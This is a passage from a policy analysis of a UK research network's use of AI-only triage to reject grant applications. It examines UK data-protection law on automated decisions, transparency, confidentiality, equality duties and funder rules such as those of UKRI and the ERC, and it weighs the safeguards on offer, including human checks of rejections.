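If CRANE's rejections were significant decisions in the legal sense, its notice was inadequate, because telling applicants that AI might help with "initial assessment" doesn't warn them that AI alone might reject them.

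The transparency standard, which is government policy rather than law, would require more detail. It covers central departments and many of the public bodies attached to them. For each algorithmic tool, the body publishes a record of what it does, how it fits into the decision, what people check and how someone can appeal. UKRI's trial on past applications affects nobody's grant, so it probably needs no record, but a live AI triage probably would. CRANE could publish none of this without breaching the standard. An applicant could ask Oxford for the same details under freedom of information law, but the answer could take a month and might come after the rejection.

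Funders currently expect more openness from applicants than they promise in return. Under UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, applicants should declare any substantial use of AI, such as generating an abstract or developing a hypothesis, but need not declare minor uses, such as translation or cutting the word count. The policy does not commit UKRI to telling applicants when it uses AI on their applications. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), which also address funders, treat disclosure as necessary for trust, but they are not binding.

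A funder has some reason to keep the exact model and instructions secret, since applicants could tailor their applications to them. But it can tell applicants that AI may reject applications, what share it may reject and whether a person will read the rejected ones, because this information doesn't make the system easier to game. After the call closes, it could name the model and publish the instructions.

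### Keeping ideas confidential

An application contains ideas that a rival could use. English law protects information that someone shares in confidence, so a funder that receives unpublished ideas on that basis may use them only for the agreed purpose. Applicants agree to have their text assessed, but not to let an outside company keep it or train a model on it.

The confidentiality risk depends mainly on where the model runs. A funder that runs an open-weight model on its own computers discloses nothing. Using a commercial model under a contract that forbids storing applications or training on them carries more risk, though universities already accept similar arrangements for their email. A public chatbot may offer no such protection.

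CRANE had promised to share proposals only with its management team and peer reviewers. Sending them to an AI company, even under a good contract, would have been hard to reconcile with that promise. Confidentiality also matters more in cyber security than in most fields. CRANE asked applicants to identify security sensitivities and possible harmful uses of their research, so an application might describe an unfixed weakness in a real system.

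### UKRI's policy and the gap it leaves

UKRI lets applicants use generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or code), but not to write a whole application or a section of one without human involvement. They also may not use it in interviews. Reviewers and panel members may use it only to polish the language of their reviews. They may not enter any part of an application into an AI tool or speculate about whether the applicant used AI. If UKRI upholds an allegation of misconduct, it can reject the person's current applications, reclaim unspent money or bar them from applying, even indefinitely.

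The version of the policy online in July 2026 sets no rule for UKRI's own staff. The closest thing to such a rule is the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, which UKRI and six other organisations, including Wellcome and Cancer Research UK, revised in June 2026. The signatories state that they "do not use generative AI tools to make funding decisions" and that human oversight underpins their final decisions. But they may use AI tools with contractual data protection to process applications.

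It isn't clear whether triage counts as processing or as a funding decision. A funder could call it processing because it awards no money at that stage, although a rejection is final for the applicant. The joint statement lets funders go further than the shared position if they say so explicitly. A funder could therefore introduce AI-only triage openly, but could hardly introduce it as processing.

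It is also uncertain whether any of this binds CRANE. According to UKRI's *Generative artificial intelligence in application and assessment policy*, the rules apply to all UKRI funding opportunities. UKRI funded CRANE's call, but CRANE wrote it, ran it and chose the reviewers. The policy does not mention networks that pass on UKRI's money.

The rule for assessors leaves another gap because it is written for people. It bars a reviewer from asking a chatbot to judge an application, but a network that had a model judge every application without a reviewer might not break the letter of any rule. CRANE's critics can rely more safely on CRANE's own promise to follow norms broadly consistent with EPSRC's. UKRI could remove the doubt by making its AI policy a condition of every network grant.

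### What counts as a human decision

The main UK law on automated decisions changed shortly before the CRANE call. Previously, an organisation could leave a decision with serious effects entirely to a machine only if the person had explicitly consented, a contract made it necessary or another law authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make such decisions if they have safeguards that:

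- give the person information about the decision
- let the person make representations about it
- let the person obtain human intervention
- let the person contest it.

AI-only rejection is therefore not unlawful in itself. CRANE owed its applicants these safeguards if the rejections were both fully automated and significant.

A decision is fully automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Someone at CRANE presumably chose the model and set the cut-off, but those choices applied to every application alike and involved no judgement about any particular one.

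| How the funder uses AI | Meaningful human involvement? |
|---|---|
| Reviewers read every application and also see an AI score | Yes, if they feel free to disagree with the score |
| AI marks applications for rejection and people read each one, as at "la Caixa" | Yes, if the readers have the time and authority to reinstate them |
| A manager approves the AI's list without opening the applications | Probably not |
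| AI rejects applications, and a person reads one only if the applicant objects | No, because the person comes in after the decision |

CRANE's triage belongs in one of the bottom two rows, since nobody had read the rejected applications.

A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one. The standard examples are automatic refusal of credit and online recruitment without human involvement. For an early-career researcher who had asked CRANE for their own salary, rejection was much like being turned down for a job. For a professor who wanted £10,000 for a pilot study, the effect may be too small to qualify.

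A funder could also argue that the decision concerns an organisation rather than a person, because only eligible research organisations could receive CRANE's money, but this argument is weak when the funder scores the named researcher's track record. No British court appears to have ruled on whether a grant rejection is significant. The law probably protected only some of CRANE's applicants, and a funder that can't tell which ones would do best to offer the safeguards to all of them.

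Stricter rules apply when the decision relies on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. If an applicant mentions an illness to explain a gap in their publications, the application contains health data. The funder would then generally need the applicant's explicit consent or a specific legal basis to let AI decide alone. It would be simpler to remove such passages before a model reads the text.

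### The equality duty

The equality duty applies earlier, when a public body decides whether to use a system. The body must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. It must look into the system's likely effects, but it doesn't have to achieve equal pass rates.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty in its use of live facial recognition, because the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. A funder that introduced AI triage without testing it for bias would be open to the same criticism. UKRI accepts that the duty applies to its changes to grant assessment. The swap test described earlier would be a cheap way for a small funder to show that it had checked for bias.

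The duty covers characteristics such as sex, race, age and disability, but not the prestige of an applicant's university. Experiments on language models have found bias based on university prestige more consistently than any other bias. An AI that marked down every applicant from a little-known university might not raise a legal equality problem unless some protected group was more common at those universities.

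### Rules in other countries

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds researcher-led projects for the EU, is stricter than UK law. The ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) bases its rules on the principles that reviewers must keep proposals confidential and must not delegate the evaluation. Reviewers may use AI to polish their language or to look up background on a topic. They must not use it to write a first draft of a review, to check whether a review has missed anything important, or to summarise a proposal as a substitute for reading it in full.

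The ERC separates the two principles, so a secure model solves only one of the problems. A reviewer who runs a model on their own computer discloses nothing, but still may not ask it whether a proposal's method is sound. Earlier bans relied more on confidentiality. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health and the Australian Research Council both barred reviewers from using generative AI, mainly because of confidentiality, Science reported at the time. Several scientists pointed out even then that some models work offline.

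The ERC's rules apply to its reviewers and do not directly cover triage by a funder's own staff. But a funder that accepted the same principle could hardly let a model assess applications alone while forbidding reviewers to assess them with a model's help.

The "la Caixa" Foundation lets AI models assess the merit of proposals, which the ERC forbids. A person still reads each proposal before it is rejected, as the ERC's rules also require. CRANE's triage would not have met either funder's standard.

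### Who is responsible for a rejection

UKRI currently designs the process and chooses the reviewers, but largely leaves the outcome to academics. Thelwall and colleagues argue that AI scoring would move responsibility for the outcome from academics to the funder, partly if the AI supports reviewers and fully if it replaces them. The funder would have to watch for bias and other unintended effects. It would also have to reassure the government that the money was still going to good research, and academics that the new process wasn't damaging their fields.

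When a model rejects an application, UKRI can't say that experts in the field found it weak, as it can when reviewers reject one. Responsibility falls on the people who chose and configured the model. They can explain why they used it, but not what was wrong with an application they never read. UKRI's plan for staff-led desk rejection also moves responsibility towards the funder, but in that case a named employee has read the application and can answer for the decision.

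CRANE's panel still chose the winners, but critics can object that it made no decision about the applications rejected at triage, which it never saw. This objection would be much weaker if the panel had approved the triage beforehand, looked at a sample of the rejections and been free to recall any application. CRANE's call document provides for none of these.

A better defence is that small grants don't justify a full review. Suppose three reviewers each spend two hours on an application, their time is worth £50 an hour and one application in five succeeds. Reviewing then costs £300 per application, or £1,500 per award. This is 3% of a £50,000 grant but 15% of a £10,000 one. The argument supports a lighter review for the smallest grants, but not removing people altogether. At the same rate, a ten-minute read costs about £8 per application, or roughly £40 per award.

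Delay also harms applicants, especially those on short contracts, and competitions take time away from research. Salmon reports that the science minister, Chris McDonald, has called funding competitions a "value-destroying activity". Slow human review is not always careful, either. According to The Open University, Petr Knoth, one of the researchers behind the UKRI test, says that tired reviewers often produce lottery-like outcomes. When the American ban came in, the geneticist Jake Michaelson told *Science* that he would rather have ChatGPT-4 review his proposals than a lazy human.

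These are good reasons to use AI somewhere in the process, but they don't require it to reject applications alone. The slow part of a review is finding several experts and waiting for their reports, whereas one person could skim 50 rejected applications in little more than a day. CRANE almost certainly lost more time by restarting its review than such a check would have taken.

### Reasons and a way to contest them

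English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, and the courts have been reluctant to demand them for academic judgements. In 1993 the High Court held that the higher education funding council did not have to explain the low research rating it had given the Institute of Dental Surgery, although the rating cost the institute money. The court treated the rating as an academic judgement. That reasoning applies poorly to a rejection decided by AI alone, since no academic has exercised judgement.

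A language model can easily write reasons for a score, but they may not explain the result. If the score is an average of several runs, each with its own written assessment, the assessments may disagree about the same method, and no single one accounts for the average. A fixed cut-off also makes the result harder to explain, because an application can fail without any serious weakness. An honest explanation would then be, for example, that the application scored 4.6, the cut-off was 4.7 and a gap of this size may be noise.

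Applicants can ask a funder for a copy of their personal data and should normally receive it within a month. If the ruling on exam scripts applies to grants, the copy should include the AI's scores and comments. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have also had to provide a way to complain about their use of personal data and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. An applicant who is still unhappy can complain to the data protection regulator.

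Getting the decision changed is harder. Funders usually consider complaints about procedure but not about academic judgement. CRANE's call document sets out no appeal route and leaves final funding decisions to CRANE's discretion. A court can review whether a public body acted lawfully and kept its promises, but it might regard a network's small-grants scheme as a private matter between universities. A court case would also easily cost more than a £10,000 grant.

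The rules on automated decisions can therefore give an applicant more recourse than they would have after a human review. If an AI-only rejection is significant, the applicant can insist that a person look at the case, whereas someone who lost out because of one unusually harsh reviewer normally can't insist on another look.

This right could remove much of the saving that made AI attractive to the funder. Applicants lose little by objecting, so most of those rejected have good reason to do it. If AI rejects 50 of 100 applications and 40 of the rejected applicants ask for a full human review, reviewers still have to assess 90 applications. Reviewing only the rejections that applicants contest may also favour confident applicants and those whose universities have experienced research offices. A short human check of every rejection before the letters go out avoids both problems.

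A successful appeal does little for the applicant if the funder has already spent the budget. After a 50% cut, some applications under appeal would probably deserve funding, so a funder would need to hold back some money or delay its awards until the appeals were over. CRANE avoided this problem by reassessing everything.

### What academics accept, and the safeguards on offer

There is little survey evidence on how UK academics feel about AI in grant decisions. Thelwall and colleagues cite *REF-AI* (Watermeyer, Phipps and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that UK academics are reluctant to let AI evaluate them. That project concerned the national assessment of university research, which judges completed work. Academics could be more favourable to AI in grant decisions, because it would spare them some reviewing, or less favourable, because a grant decision can lead to someone losing a job. The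 protests over CRANE, like the survey, suggest reluctance, but people who are content with a decision rarely protest, and the protests don't show how many academics would accept AI as one input among several.

Whether academics accept AI scoring may depend on how funders use it. Academics already tolerate partial lotteries, in which applicants get no reasons for the result, but funders announce these lotteries beforehand and normally use them only among applications that people have judged good enough. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI scores might replace random selection in such cases. An AI used this way would do much less harm than one that decides which applications people read.

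*Funding by Algorithm* grew out of two years of work with 13 funders, including Research England and the "la Caixa" Foundation. Its foreword rejects automated funding decisions. Its central themes include keeping humans in the loop, bringing in staff who understand AI, evaluating systems and sharing experience between funders. It defines an AI system broadly, to include the people, data and processes around the model. Under that definition, a funder has to test where the cutoff is set and the human checkers' work, as well as the model's scores.

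Small networks would benefit most from sharing experience. CRANE could hardly have afforded a legal review, a bias test and a hidden trial for a call worth £580,000. UKRI could do that work once, then give every network it funds an approved model and standard wording for the call document, and set a minimum requirement for human checks. Responsibility would then rest more clearly with UKRI, which has the money and the past applications to test such a system properly.
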